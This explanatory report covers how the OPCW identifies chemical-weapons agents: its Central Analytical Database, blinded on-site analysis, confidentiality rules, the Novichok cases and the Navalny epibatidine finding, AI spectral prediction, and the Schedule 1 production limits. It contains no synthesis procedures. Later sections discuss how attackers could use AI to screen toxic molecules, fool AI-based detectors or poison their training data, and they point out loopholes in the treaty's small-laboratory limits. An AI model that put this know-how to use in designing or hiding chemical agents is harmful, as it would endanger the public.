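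The veto can also hurt the firm it is supposed to protect. According to the OPCW, the Validation Group has two classes of non-scheduled chemicals whose only purpose is to remove false positives at plants that handle certain Schedule 2 precursors. These chemicals resemble the scheduled ones closely enough to be mistaken for them. In a hypothetical example, a harmless ingredient scores 83 out of 100 against the entry for a scheduled precursor and 97 against its own entry. With both entries available, the analyst can identify the ingredient correctly. If the government has refused all non-scheduled data, the analyst sees only the match to the precursor, and the company has to explain a chemical it never had.

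The Council repeated the rule when it approved data that included tandem mass spectra, which are not in the on-site database (OPCW, 2021). The rule is therefore not tied to one library or instrument, and would presumably apply if inspectors later took tandem equipment into the field. It covers the use of data "during inspections", and the 2017 decision does not mention designated laboratories that analyse samples elsewhere.

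### From the factory floor to a result

Inspectors take samples only occasionally, mostly at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. According to the UK government, the OPCW carries out about ten inspections of all kinds a year in Britain. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team arrives. A team normally has two to four inspectors, and sampling usually adds two more.

The OPCW ships the instruments straight to the plant, where British officials check them. In other inspections the check happens at the airport. States have had a right to examine the team's approved equipment since the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997). The check gives the host some assurance that a device presented as a chemical detector is not also copying files from the company's network.

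The company provides a laboratory of about 20 square metres with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. The inspectors agree with the company and the officials where and when to take samples. Plant staff then take them while the inspectors and officials watch. This spares the inspectors from operating unfamiliar equipment and makes it harder for the company to complain later that the inspectors contaminated the sample.

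An inspector prepares the sample, adding an approved derivatisation reagent if necessary, and injects it into the gas chromatograph. As the components emerge, the mass spectrometer records a rapid series of spectra. Components may emerge at nearly the same time, so one spectrum can contain fragments of two or three chemicals. Software separates the chemicals by grouping fragments whose signals rise and fall together. NIST developed AMDIS, a widely used program for this, with the Convention's inspections in mind. The US Department of Defense provided funding.

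The program then compares each separated spectrum and its retention index with the library the team selected. In an open analysis, the inspector can see everything the instrument recorded, including components that match nothing. OPCW inspectors can instead use a "blinded" mode, in which the software shows only matches to the selected library.

A simplified model makes the effect clearer. Let *C* be the set of components in the sample and *L* the selected library. For a component *c* and an entry *l*, let *s*(*c*, *l*) be the similarity of their spectra and *d*(*c*, *l*) the gap between their retention indices. In blinded mode the inspector sees only

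{ *l* in *L* : *s*(*c*, *l*) ≥ *s*₀ and *d*(*c*, *l*) ≤ *d*₀ for some *c* in *C* }

where *s*₀ and *d*₀ are thresholds chosen beforehand. Suppose that a sample has 40 components, the similarity threshold is 80 out of 100 and the indices must agree within 20 units. One component scores 91 against an entry for a scheduled chemical, and their indices are 7 units apart. Another scores 84 against a different entry, but the indices differ by 60. The inspector sees one name. The other 39 components, which may include an additive that the company has spent years perfecting, stay off the screen.

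The protection lasts only until someone needs to examine the data behind the result. A match gives an analyst reason to examine the actual spectrum, particularly if the company disputes it, and the company may then have to give access to that part of the recording. The instrument also measures and stores data on all 40 components, whether or not the screen shows them, so someone has to deal with that data. In Britain, officials check at the end of an inspection that the team has erased its computer drives and is not taking away any information without the company's consent.

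Blinding has a drawback for the inspectors too, because they cannot notice and question an unfamiliar peak. A dangerous chemical with no entry in *L* produces the same blank screen as a harmless one. A company with nothing to hide may therefore prefer an open analysis, which gives a more convincing result.

This arrangement hides the company's chemistry from the inspectors but does not hide the library from the host, whose government can ask for its own copy. An examiner with hazardous AI test questions would often also need to hide the questions from the company being tested, because a company that sees them can train its system to pass.

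If the plant has no room for the equipment, the team can analyse the samples at another site nearby. Under the British guidance, samples go to designated laboratories abroad only as a last resort and with the national authority's agreement. Doing more of the work on the premises means that less of the company's material leaves its control.

### What the confidentiality rules cover

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to ask for only the minimum information it needs and makes the Director-General chiefly responsible for protecting that information. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and they may see confidential information only on a need-to-know basis.

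The Annex gives two grounds for treating information as confidential. The State Party that supplied the information, and to which it refers, may designate it as confidential, or the Director-General may judge that disclosure would damage the State Party to which it refers or the machinery for implementing the treaty. A nerve agent's mass spectrum does not fit either ground well, because it is a property of a molecule and refers to no state. The Director-General could argue that releasing it would damage verification, for example by helping a cheat fool an instrument. Neither ground covers danger to the public from the information itself.

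Under its confidentiality policy the OPCW uses three classification levels, which appear as letters in the reference numbers of its documents. The OPCW's record of the October 2017 Council session has examples of each:

| Level | Harm that disclosure would do to the Convention's work or to a state's or firm's interests | Document before the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted (R) | Some | Part of the amendments to an inspection agreement with Spain for a Schedule 1 facility |
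| Protected (P) | Substantial | Russia's paper on its progress in destroying chemical weapons |
| Highly Protected (HP) | Serious | Supplement to the annual report on verification |

The decision on the database, adopted at the same session, has none of these letters. Its annex contains only names, codes and justifications, so the spectra themselves might still have a higher classification. Still, the Council was evidently willing to let the public read what was going into the library while withholding details of one Spanish facility.

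Companies have a direct say in how the OPCW classifies information about them. A British firm ticks a box to set the confidentiality level of its annual declaration (UK government, 2025). This level does not cover what inspectors learn on a visit. After an inspection, the company agrees a separate classification for the preliminary report, and the UK government recommends using the same level as for the declaration.

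Much of the protection comes from ordinary measures rather than classification. Under "managed access", staff can clear unrelated papers from an office, cover equipment, log off computers or let the inspectors choose a few documents at random from a larger set. British officials advise firms to use managed access sparingly, because routinely covering things makes inspectors suspicious. If a lack of access prevents the team from confirming that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent, the inspection report may record an "uncertainty", which all States Parties are likely to notice, and the company could face prosecution. With a few exceptions, British law also makes it a crime to disclose, without authority, information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act.

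According to the OPCW, the Conference set up a commission at its first session, in May 1997, to settle disputes over confidentiality. States that believe the OPCW has mishandled their secrets can take their case to it, but they are unlikely to receive much money because the Annex frees the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff.

Governments and the Secretariat can send each other classified documents electronically through the Secure Information Exchange system. A 2021 OPCW report put the system under the same heading as electronic declarations, the sort of material the system is meant to protect. The announcement of version 28 of the database does not mention the system and gives an email address for download requests. The OPCW does not appear to treat the database as it treats a company's production figures, though the download may well be secure.

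On this evidence, the restrictions mostly protect inspected states and firms. The consent rule shows this most clearly. A government may keep a full copy of the database and still forbid inspectors to use part of it at a nearby factory, which would make no sense if the aim were to keep the data from people who might misuse them. The distribution rules support this conclusion less strongly. The OPCW makes people ask for the database instead of posting it online, perhaps partly because of what it contains and perhaps also to keep a record of who has which version.

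### When secrets have got out

The best-known attacks on the OPCW's secrecy sought information about its investigations. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their hired car held equipment for intercepting wireless network traffic. The Netherlands expelled them and made the case public in October. Dutch officials said they had stopped the operation before it succeeded, and that the four had planned to travel on to Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. Spiez is a designated laboratory and a large contributor to the database.

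The OPCW was then dealing with the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. The day after the Dutch stopped the four officers, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted what he called confidential findings by Spiez on the Salisbury samples, including traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent. The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample that the OPCW's laboratory had prepared to check the quality of the analysis. It had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. If Lavrov's source was genuine, the leak revealed a laboratory whose role the OPCW would not normally disclose and a test that works only if outsiders do not know about it.

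A year later, in May 2019, someone inside the OPCW leaked an internal engineering assessment from the investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Its author doubted that two gas cylinders found there had fallen from an aircraft. WikiLeaks published more internal documents over the following months. In February 2020, investigators appointed by the next Director-General, Fernando Arias, reported that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Critics of the investigation regard the documents as evidence that the OPCW suppressed dissent, while Arias stood by the investigation's findings.

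These leaks exposed laboratory work and arguments among staff. None of them is a known case of someone stealing the Central Analytical Database. A government that wanted the database would hardly need to spy on the building from a car fitted with antennas, because it could request a copy.

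## What happens when a dangerous chemical is missing from the database

The Central Analytical Database can help inspectors identify a chemical only after someone has measured it. For years it was probably of little use against the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed. Descriptions of them had been in print for at least a decade when someone used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. As far as is known, the OPCW first approved database entries for such agents three years after the attack.

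### What the OPCW knew before 2018

Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published drawings of the molecules in a 2008 book and reported that they were highly toxic. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board discussed the agents in 2011 but could not confirm his claims, because nobody had verified the agents' existence or properties in peer-reviewed literature (*Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, 2012). In a paper for its 2013 review conference, the OPCW noted that the Board had made no specific recommendation to change the schedules. The Convention already banned any such weapon, whether or not a schedule listed it.

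Alexander Kelle, an OPCW policy officer from 2013 to 2019, later reviewed the evidence in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. He found that the published structures contradicted one another. Some of the chemicals had appeared in Soviet journals and patents around 1970, but the Soviet researchers did not describe them as weapons and mentioned few uses apart from pesticides. Other writers began to link them to the Novichoks in the late 2000s, without evidence that anyone could check.

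Secrecy was one reason for the lack of data. Even after the Salisbury attack, many details remained "protected or unknown", according to *Chemical Weapons*, a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science office. Adding the chemical to the database in the normal way would also have revealed the secret, because a contributor has to submit the chemical's structure and the Validation Group publishes its name. Another reason was that a laboratory without inside knowledge would have had to make an extremely dangerous chemical relying on a book, without knowing whether it was the right one.

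The schedules were a smaller obstacle. The Board observed that some of Mirzayanov's structures already belonged to a family of chemicals in Schedule 2, so a laboratory could have submitted data on them as scheduled chemicals. Others were not on any schedule.

The Board was also concerned about unlisted chemicals in general. In 2012 inspectors could not analyse a sample for them on site and had to send it to a designated laboratory, which the Board called "a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons". It added that no designated laboratory had yet done an off-site analysis for the OPCW. The Board asked the Secretariat to make sure the database was adequate for future challenges, but could not say which Novichok spectra to add.

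### What Iranian chemists measured in 2016

The main exception to the lack of measurements came from Iran. Hosseini, Saeidian and colleagues (2016), in *Fragmentation pathways and structural characterization of organophosphorus compounds*, studied how chemicals relevant to the Convention break up in a mass spectrometer. They used the electron-beam method described earlier and tandem mass spectrometry with electrospray ionisation, which produces ions from a liquid sample. In their view, identifying such chemicals unambiguously requires reference spectra, skill in interpreting them and the ability to make small amounts of a suspected chemical quickly.

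According to Kelle, the team worked at an OPCW designated laboratory and called one of the chemicals a Novichok. They made only enough of it to measure and did not purify it. Kelle found no independent way to check whether it was one of the Soviet agents.

It has not been established that these data entered the Central Analytical Database, although some websites claim they did. One of the five authors, Mohammad Taghi Naseri, shares his name with an Iranian specialist whom the Validation Group welcomed to its retention index subgroup in March 2015 (OPCW, 2015). If he is the same person, the team included someone who knew how to submit data, but it may not have submitted any. In 2018 the Scientific Advisory Board recommended making data on the new agents available to the Secretariat and the designated laboratories, which suggests that existing coverage was poor at best.

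The Iranian spectrum would not have identified the Salisbury agent in any case, because the Iranian chemical belonged to a different chemical group from the one in which diplomats later placed the agent. Having a closely related chemical in the library can help an expert interpret an unfamiliar spectrum, but a program searching for a match would probably have missed the agent.

### How the OPCW confirmed the Salisbury agent

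Someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. Eight days later the British prime minister, Theresa May, announced that the poison was a Novichok. That speed suggests British government chemists had a good idea of what to look for, even though the OPCW's advisers had been unable to confirm that such agents existed.

Russia denied involvement and proposed that Britain use the Convention's procedure for clarifying disputes between two states. Britain instead asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. An OPCW team collected its own environmental and medical samples. Several designated laboratories analysed them independently and found the same chemical as the British laboratory.

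The public summary, in April, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical without naming it. The OPCW put the name and structure in a classified report for States Parties. But the British ambassador, Peter Wilson, told reporters that the OPCW had "found what we found, and that is a Novichok", as PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reported.

A gap in the database does not necessarily prevent identification. Once a government proposes a structure, a well-equipped laboratory can obtain or make that chemical and compare it with the sample. Working out the structure without such a proposal is harder. An inspector at a factory is even less likely to identify the missing chemical, particularly in the blinded mode.

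In May 2018 the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board to review what was known about new types of nerve agent, and asked governments to send the Board information. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent scientific papers and patents it had already used to suggest that Western states might have invented the Novichoks. Most of the patents were for treatments for poisoning, and the rest were for things like protection and decontamination. They mentioned Novichoks only in long lists of chemicals the inventions might work against.

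The Board found no documents with verifiable data on toxicity, medical treatment, protective equipment or methods of detection. It delivered its advice on 3 July, three days after the same agent had poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. A fuller database probably would not have saved her, because a reference spectrum can identify a substance only after someone has suspected it and taken a sample.

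### How states added the agents to Schedule 1

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an amendment to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposals in November. Both sides wanted to list two of the same chemical families. The joint proposal covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, by Kelle's estimate, while Russia's version of the two families covered seven. Russia also proposed listing other groups of chemicals, including some that nobody had associated with the name Novichok.

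Russia objected that the broad definition might include chemicals with fairly low toxicity. Some academic chemists thought that neither proposal covered enough. A broad family seems the better choice for a ban, because someone could avoid a short list by altering a molecule slightly, and the Board could find no legitimate commercial use for these families.

The Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019. In February it voted down the Russian package, largely because the Secretariat thought one of the package's five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the Conference. Russia revised its package, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus, as C-24/DEC.4 and C-24/DEC.5. They took effect in June 2020, adding four entries to Schedule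 1.

Adding measurements to the database took longer. The Validation Group considered data on the new chemicals in September 2020, and the Council approved entries in March 2021 and March 2022. The OPCW's public documents on the amendments, the Handbook on Chemicals and the database decisions do not use the word "Novichok", so someone who searches them by that name will miss the relevant chemicals.

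Each molecule needs its own database entry, even though a single amendment can ban 300 billion of them. At its April 2026 rate of 48 mass spectra of scheduled chemicals per meeting, the Validation Group would need about three billion years to cover the molecules in the joint proposal. Most of these molecules will never be made, so the practical difficulty is choosing which few to measure.

### What secrecy protected and what it cost

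Governments reasonably feared that more information about the Novichoks would help somebody make them. Kelle reports that delegates often raised this concern during the debate on the schedules. The published structures were inconsistent, so a would-be poisoner could not tell which molecules worked. An official report confirming a structure would have removed much of that doubt. The classified annexes and careful summaries therefore gave some protection, even though Mirzayanov's book was on sale.

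The secrecy was less successful at keeping the agents from people who already had them or knew how to make them. It also left doctors and emergency services without reliable advice on treatment and equipment, and the OPCW with too little data to prepare its inspectors. Governments could exploit the uncertainty by blaming one another for inventing the agents. Kelle judges that the papers and patents Russia cited could not support such accusations, but few diplomats could check this, and the OPCW had no validated record of its own to set against them.

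Some of what the OPCW withheld in April 2018 also became public within two years. In November 2019, states adopted amendments that included the families' general formulas, and diplomats said the Salisbury agent belonged to one of those families. The amendments revealed less than the classified report because the exact molecule was still not officially named, but they gave chemists enough information to work with.

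Research increased after the attack. Kelle lists guidance for emergency workers, toxicity calculations and experiments on detection and decontamination. Some of this work appeared before the amendments, so it is hard to know how much was due to listing the chemicals. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OPCW's working group on AI wrote that public information on the four new Schedule 1 entries remained scarce after they were listed, which made it harder for the OPCW to choose protective and detection equipment.

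In 2018 the Board advised governments to share information with the Secretariat in a way that limited the risk of proliferation. A government could have supplied a spectrum without explaining how to make the chemical, but a useful spectrum has to come with the chemical's structure, which was part of the secret. The ordinary database process has no obvious place for an entry that only a few laboratories may see. Allowing such an entry would have made the data harder for other states to scrutinise, but it would have been better than having no entry when inspectors needed it.

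### The poison found in Navalny in 2020

The amended schedules had been in force for about two months when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020. Doctors in Berlin found signs of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a substance that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs, and treated him with atropine, an antidote. These were the first strong indications of a nerve agent, according to Arms Control Law's *History of nerve agent assassinations*. A German military laboratory designated by the OPCW for biomedical analysis then identified a Novichok.

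Germany requested a technical assistance visit, and the OPCW reported that the chemical was not on any of the schedules. It combined features of several chemicals that states had just added to Schedule 1. Although the broad definition covered hundreds of billions of molecules, it did not include this chemical.

Laboratories can sometimes find evidence of an unfamiliar nerve agent without having its spectrum. Nerve agents attach to enzymes in the blood, so an analyst can look for a known piece of the enzyme with added mass, which is a clue to what the agent was. Kelle's list of newer research includes a blood test of this type for Novichok exposure, published in 2021. The test can show that a person was exposed, but it may not reveal the agent's full structure, because part of the molecule usually breaks off when it binds.

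### The toxin reported in 2026

Alexey Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) calls the presence of the toxin conclusive and poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death. Meduza's *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin* (2026) adds, citing The Insider, that the samples were smuggled abroad and that several laboratories independently reached the same result.

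Russia denies the accusation. In March 2026, its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, suggested that someone could have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples during their long stay in the West. He also complained that the five governments had not explained how they obtained the samples. The Russian state agency TASS reported his remarks in *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, and he offered no evidence of tampering in its account. Still, agreement between laboratories does not show what happened to a sample before it reached them. The finding is strong evidence that the samples contained epibatidine and somewhat weaker evidence about how it got there. The joint statement refers only to national laboratories, not to an analysis by the OPCW like those in 2018 and 2020.

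This case differs from the Novichok cases because epibatidine was not a secret. Pharmacologists have published research on it since the 1990s, so a laboratory that suspected epibatidine could have consulted published measurements. The main difficulty would have been thinking to look for it. Epibatidine is not on the schedules, so an analyst whose library covered only scheduled chemicals would have found no match.

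Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026) reported that Tarabrin also argued that toxins are outside the OPCW's remit because they fall under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. This argument is weak because Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and the Convention's ban covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin. The five governments accused Russia of breaking both treaties.

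The OPCW's advisory board anticipated this kind of dispute in 2012, when it warned that toxins "risk falling between the two conventions" and recommended closer contact between their experts. By then it had proposed identification criteria for saxitoxin and ricin. A library of ordinary spectra may not be enough to identify ricin, because it is a protein with several natural variants, whereas each nerve agent is a single small molecule. The Board proposed a definition of ricin in 2008 and later revised it to exclude similar molecules that researchers were studying as cancer drugs. Laboratories also had trouble sending one another ricin samples for a joint exercise, which made it harder to compare their methods.

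The OPCW later set up a temporary working group on analysing biological toxins. The Board's agenda included an update from this group shortly before the group finished its report in April 2023 (OPCW, 2023).

### Calculating a spectrum that nobody has measured

Spectral prediction can extend a library without first making every chemical in it. A program takes a molecule's structure and calculates the spectrum an instrument would record. The OPCW's working group on AI calls this forward modelling. Inverse modelling starts with a measured spectrum and proposes structures that could have produced it.

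Some of the calculation is simple arithmetic. A chemist can work out a molecule's exact mass and isotope pattern from its formula and a table of atomic masses. But isomers have the same formula, so to distinguish them, a model has to predict which bonds will break and how many fragments of each kind will reach the detector.

Older methods calculate the behaviour of the molecule's electrons from quantum mechanics, which can take a long time. Many newer programs use a graph neural network, a type of AI model that represents atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing it. Over several rounds, the model updates each list using those of neighbouring atoms, so that the list also reflects the atom's surroundings. A final calculation turns the lists into predicted fragments or signals. Developers train the model by comparing its predictions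 with measured spectra and adjusting it to reduce the errors.

The working group says that such models are orders of magnitude faster than the older calculations, so they can be used to create libraries of predicted spectra for millions of molecules that no chemist has made. For suspected weapons, the OPCW could also include breakdown products and closely related compounds. The working group hopes that inspectors could then recognise a new agent as soon as it appeared, without having to learn its properties from an attack.

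The group gives few figures for accuracy. It describes predictions for nuclear magnetic resonance as close to experimental accuracy for many classes of chemical but does not state the size of the error. The studies it cites include one from 2022 in which Keunhong Jeong and colleagues predicted the signals of new types of nerve agent and compiled them into a database.

The group cites a 2018 study by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues in which models predicted the results of nine toxicity tests for 190,000 chemicals, with an average "balanced accuracy" of 87%. This measure averages the shares of toxic and non-toxic chemicals that a model identifies correctly, so a model cannot score well just by calling everything harmless. Repeating the animal tests gave the same result 81% of the time on average. The models' accuracy is impressive for screening chemicals, but it is not direct evidence of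 whether a model can predict a spectrum.

Good average performance also doesn't guarantee good performance on Novichoks. Models learn from measured spectra, and few laboratories have published spectra of these agents. This shortage makes predictions most needed where they are hardest to test. A government with confidential measurements could help by checking a model's predictions against them and reporting only the size of the errors.

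### Could a predicted spectrum count as evidence?

A predicted spectrum could not currently meet the standard for a certified database entry. Most of the OPCW's submission form would be blank because the spectrum was not measured on an instrument. An accused government could also reasonably ask how often the model had been wrong about similar chemicals, and so far there is little basis for an answer.

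A very large library also produces more false matches. If each unrelated entry has a probability *p* of resembling the sample closely enough to pass the search threshold, a library of *N* entries will produce about *N* × *p* false matches. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a library of 5,000 measured spectra gives half a false match on average, but a library of five million predicted spectra gives 500. Checking the retention index might remove 19 out of every 20, leaving 25. These numbers are invented, and in practice the retention index is less useful for ruling out an agent's closest relatives, which tend to have similar spectra and similar indices.

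The database rules already allow calculated retention indices for some chemicals, and the OPCW could develop a similar rule for predicted spectra. That rule would have to require more than the three test chemicals that suffice for an index, because a spectrum has many peaks rather than a single value. It should also require labels on predicted entries so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

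Until then, prediction is more useful for deciding what to measure. A laboratory with an unexplained sample could search the predicted library, choose the most plausible candidates and obtain or make a small amount of each to compare with the sample. The final identification would still depend on a real substance, but chemists might have to make two or three agents instead of dozens. This would have been valuable in 2012, when the Board could not tell which of the published Novichok structures were genuine, because a model could have predicted a spectrum for every one of them.

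The working group expects useful results from the OPCW's AI Research Challenge, which has tested methods for predicting spectra and other properties. It recommends that the Secretariat evaluate existing models and develop its own if necessary (Recommendation 9).

### How the same tools could help an attacker

Recommendation 14 goes further, asking the Secretariat to explore AI tools that would map chemicals similar to known agents. These tools could predict each chemical's spectra, toxicity, vapour pressure, stability and ease of detection. They could also search for new ways to produce agents, especially from ingredients that nobody controls.

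Some of this would help the OPCW prepare, but the results could be far more dangerous than the Central Analytical Database. An attacker would learn very little from a predicted spectrum alone, but a list of new molecules ranked by toxicity and difficulty of detection, with production routes attached, would be close to a weapons development plan. Recommendation 14 does not specify who would keep the results or who could see them. The Secretariat would be wise to store the spectra separately from the toxicity rankings and production routes, because inspectors need only the spectra to identify a sample.

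Attackers could also run similar searches. The working group warns that public prediction programs may let people with limited training in chemistry screen large numbers of molecules for harmful properties, without doing laboratory work that someone might notice. Predicting that a chemical is highly toxic does not produce it, and a model may be wrong about an unusual molecule. But screening lets an attacker discard many unsuitable molecules before spending money or taking risks.

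The group is also concerned that someone could design a hazardous molecule to fool an AI-based detector. Publishing the detector's model would let outside scientists look for such failures, but it would also let an attacker privately test candidates as often as they liked. An attacker might instead tamper with the training data, so the group wants safeguards for the data, the model and its results. Fooling the detector is harder in practice than on a computer, because the molecule must also be toxic, stable and possible to make. A second instrument that measures a different property makes it harder still, as does an analyst who can see the raw spectrum and question unexplained peaks from a supposedly harmless substance.

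## How much of a Schedule 1 chemical may be made, and for what

To confirm the presence of a nerve agent, a laboratory usually needs a little of the agent for comparison. The Convention controls who may make it, where and in what quantity. The rules are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*), and they allow up to a tonne a year for some purposes. But the exemption for very small amounts does not cover defence work, which is a problem for the military laboratories that do much of the world's analysis of nerve agents.

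### The conditions that apply to every state

A State Party may produce, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This list is shorter than the Convention's general list of permitted purposes, which also includes industry and agriculture. The medical exception has a practical use because one of the nitrogen mustards on Schedule 1 is also a cancer drug.

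The state must be able to justify the types and quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals it has. It may hold at most one tonne of them in total at any time. It may also acquire at most one tonne in any year, counting what it makes, receives from other states and withdraws from chemical weapons stocks.

A state can meet the holding limit and still break the annual limit, or the reverse. If it makes 700 kg in spring and uses it all by June, the annual limit bars it from making another 700 kg in autumn, even though it would never hold more than 700 kg at once. If it starts the year with 900 kg in store, the holding limit lets it add only 100 kg until it has used or destroyed some.

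States took 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from their weapons stockpiles for permitted purposes, according to the OPCW (2025). The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, so a state that needs new material now has to make it or obtain it from another state.

A tonne is far more than any laboratory needs to identify samples, but it is small compared with past weapons programmes. The declared stockpiles came to about 70,494 tonnes. If each of the 193 States Parties held its full tonne, together they would have 0.27% of that amount.

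### Where a state may make them

By default, all production takes place at one site in each country, the single small-scale facility. Part VI allows three kinds of exception:

| Site | Purposes | Production per year | How many a state may have | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Up to the national limit of 1 tonne | One | Yes |
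| Other facility for protective purposes | Protective | Up to 10 kg | One | Yes |
| Other facility for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg at each | No fixed number | Yes |
| Small laboratory | Research, medical or pharmaceutical, but not protective | Less than 100 g at each | No fixed number | No |

These limits apply to the combined weight of all the Schedule 1 chemicals a site makes. A laboratory that makes 60 g of one and 50 g of another has passed 100 g. A laboratory that makes exactly 100 g fits neither of the last two rows, which looks like a drafting slip.

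The Convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. Its production lines may not be set up to run continuously, so staff must make each batch separately. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres.

An inspector can measure a vessel in minutes, whereas reconstructing a year's production takes much longer and depends on the host's records. But staff can refill a vessel as often as they like, so the equipment limits slow production but don't enforce the one-tonne limit, and inspectors still have to check the quantities.

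The rules for small laboratories leave two gaps. They limit how much a laboratory makes in a year but not how much it accumulates. If it made 90 g every year for ten years and used none, it would have 900 g without reaching the threshold. The state would have to justify keeping that much, but inspectors would not routinely ask about it. Part VI also sets no limit on the number of such laboratories. Fifty laboratories each making 90 g a year would produce 4.5 kg in total, less than half a percent of the national limit, and the OPCW would receive no declaration.

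### What states declare

A state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin. The declaration gives the location and a technical description, and for a single small-scale facility it also includes an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. The state must also conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how the facility will be inspected.

The state makes two more declarations every year. At least 90 days before the year begins, it lists the Schedule 1 chemicals it expects the facility to make, with quantities and purposes. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports what the facility did, including how much of each chemical the facility made, used and sent elsewhere, which scheduled precursors it used, the most it had in store at any time and how much remained at the end of the year.

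An inspector can check these figures against one another, because the stock at the end of the year should equal

stock at the start + amount made + amount received − amount used − amount sent elsewhere

Suppose a facility starts with 120 g of an agent, makes 400 g, receives none, uses 310 g and sends 50 g to another laboratory. It should have 160 g left. If the inspector finds 140 g, someone must explain what happened to the other 20 g. The precursors provide a second check, since a facility that used far more of them than its declared production requires may have made more agent than it declared.

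The amount used is the hardest figure to verify. Inspectors can weigh a stored chemical, but if staff consumed it in an experiment or destroyed it afterwards, the only record is a note in a laboratory book. Nerve agents also decompose in storage. A facility could hide a small diversion by overstating how much it used or destroyed, or how much decomposed.

States also declare how the single small-scale facility and the separate protective facility make each chemical. They need not declare methods for facilities that work only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, probably because drug companies would object to revealing their processes. The declarations give the OPCW some knowledge of production methods, which it has to rely on its confidentiality rules to protect.

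### How often inspectors come

According to the OPCW, there were 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024, so at most 4 countries had more than one. The total includes every kind of declared Schedule 1 site but not the small laboratories, and the treaty does not give the OPCW a right to know how many of those there are.

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that all 24 countries sent in their plans for 2026. The OPCW's earlier *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) recorded that 21 had met the October deadline. Belgium, Finland and Serbia were between eleven days and just under five weeks late.

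OPCW inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities in 2024, or 39%. At that rate, inspectors would visit each facility every two to three years. They visited 18% of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection and 3% of the Schedule 3 sites. A Schedule 1 inspection took an average of 21 inspector days (the number of inspectors multiplied by the days they spent), compared with about 10 for Schedule 3.

At the single small-scale facility, inspectors verify that the state has declared production correctly and stayed within one tonne. At each of the other declared facilities, they check that it makes only the chemicals on its declaration, that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any. They also have to judge whether a facility needs as much as it makes, for example by asking why it needs 8 kg of an agent when 500 g would do. Part VI also provides for on-site monitoring with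 instruments and bases the frequency of inspections on the risk that the chemicals and the facility pose.

### American and British rules

A treaty obliges states, so each government needs laws that bind companies and laboratories. American facilities must submit declarations if they make more than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals in a calendar year, or expect to in the next one, according to the US government's handbook chapter *Schedule 1 Information and Forms*. A new facility must give at least 200 days' notice before it passes that amount. The Convention requires 180 days, and the extra 20 presumably give officials time to check the forms and forward them to The Hague.

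The initial American declaration describes the facility and includes a diagram, but contains no production figures. The annual declarations contain those figures, along with the facility's coordinates, its precursors and its year-end stock.

American facilities count only the Schedule 1 chemical in a mixture. A litre of solvent with 1 mg of nerve agent in it counts as 1 mg. This rule is sensible for laboratories, which often work with very dilute solutions.

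A separate "round to zero" rule lets a facility ignore Schedule 1 chemicals that form as unavoidable by-products or impurities, if they make up 0.5% or less of the material. A tonne of an industrial product could therefore contain 5 kg of a Schedule 1 chemical, fifty times the ordinary threshold, without the plant having to declare any. The exemption is reasonable because the by-product is mixed with about two hundred times its weight of other material. The American rules therefore use concentration as well as weight as a guide to danger.

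The chapter sets its declaration threshold by weight alone, whether the work is protective or research. The treaty's exemption does not cover protective purposes, so an American laboratory should not read the threshold as permission to make 50 g for defence work without a declaration. If the handbook and the regulation differ, the regulation prevails. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals* also has a separate section of restrictions, in addition to its declaration rules.

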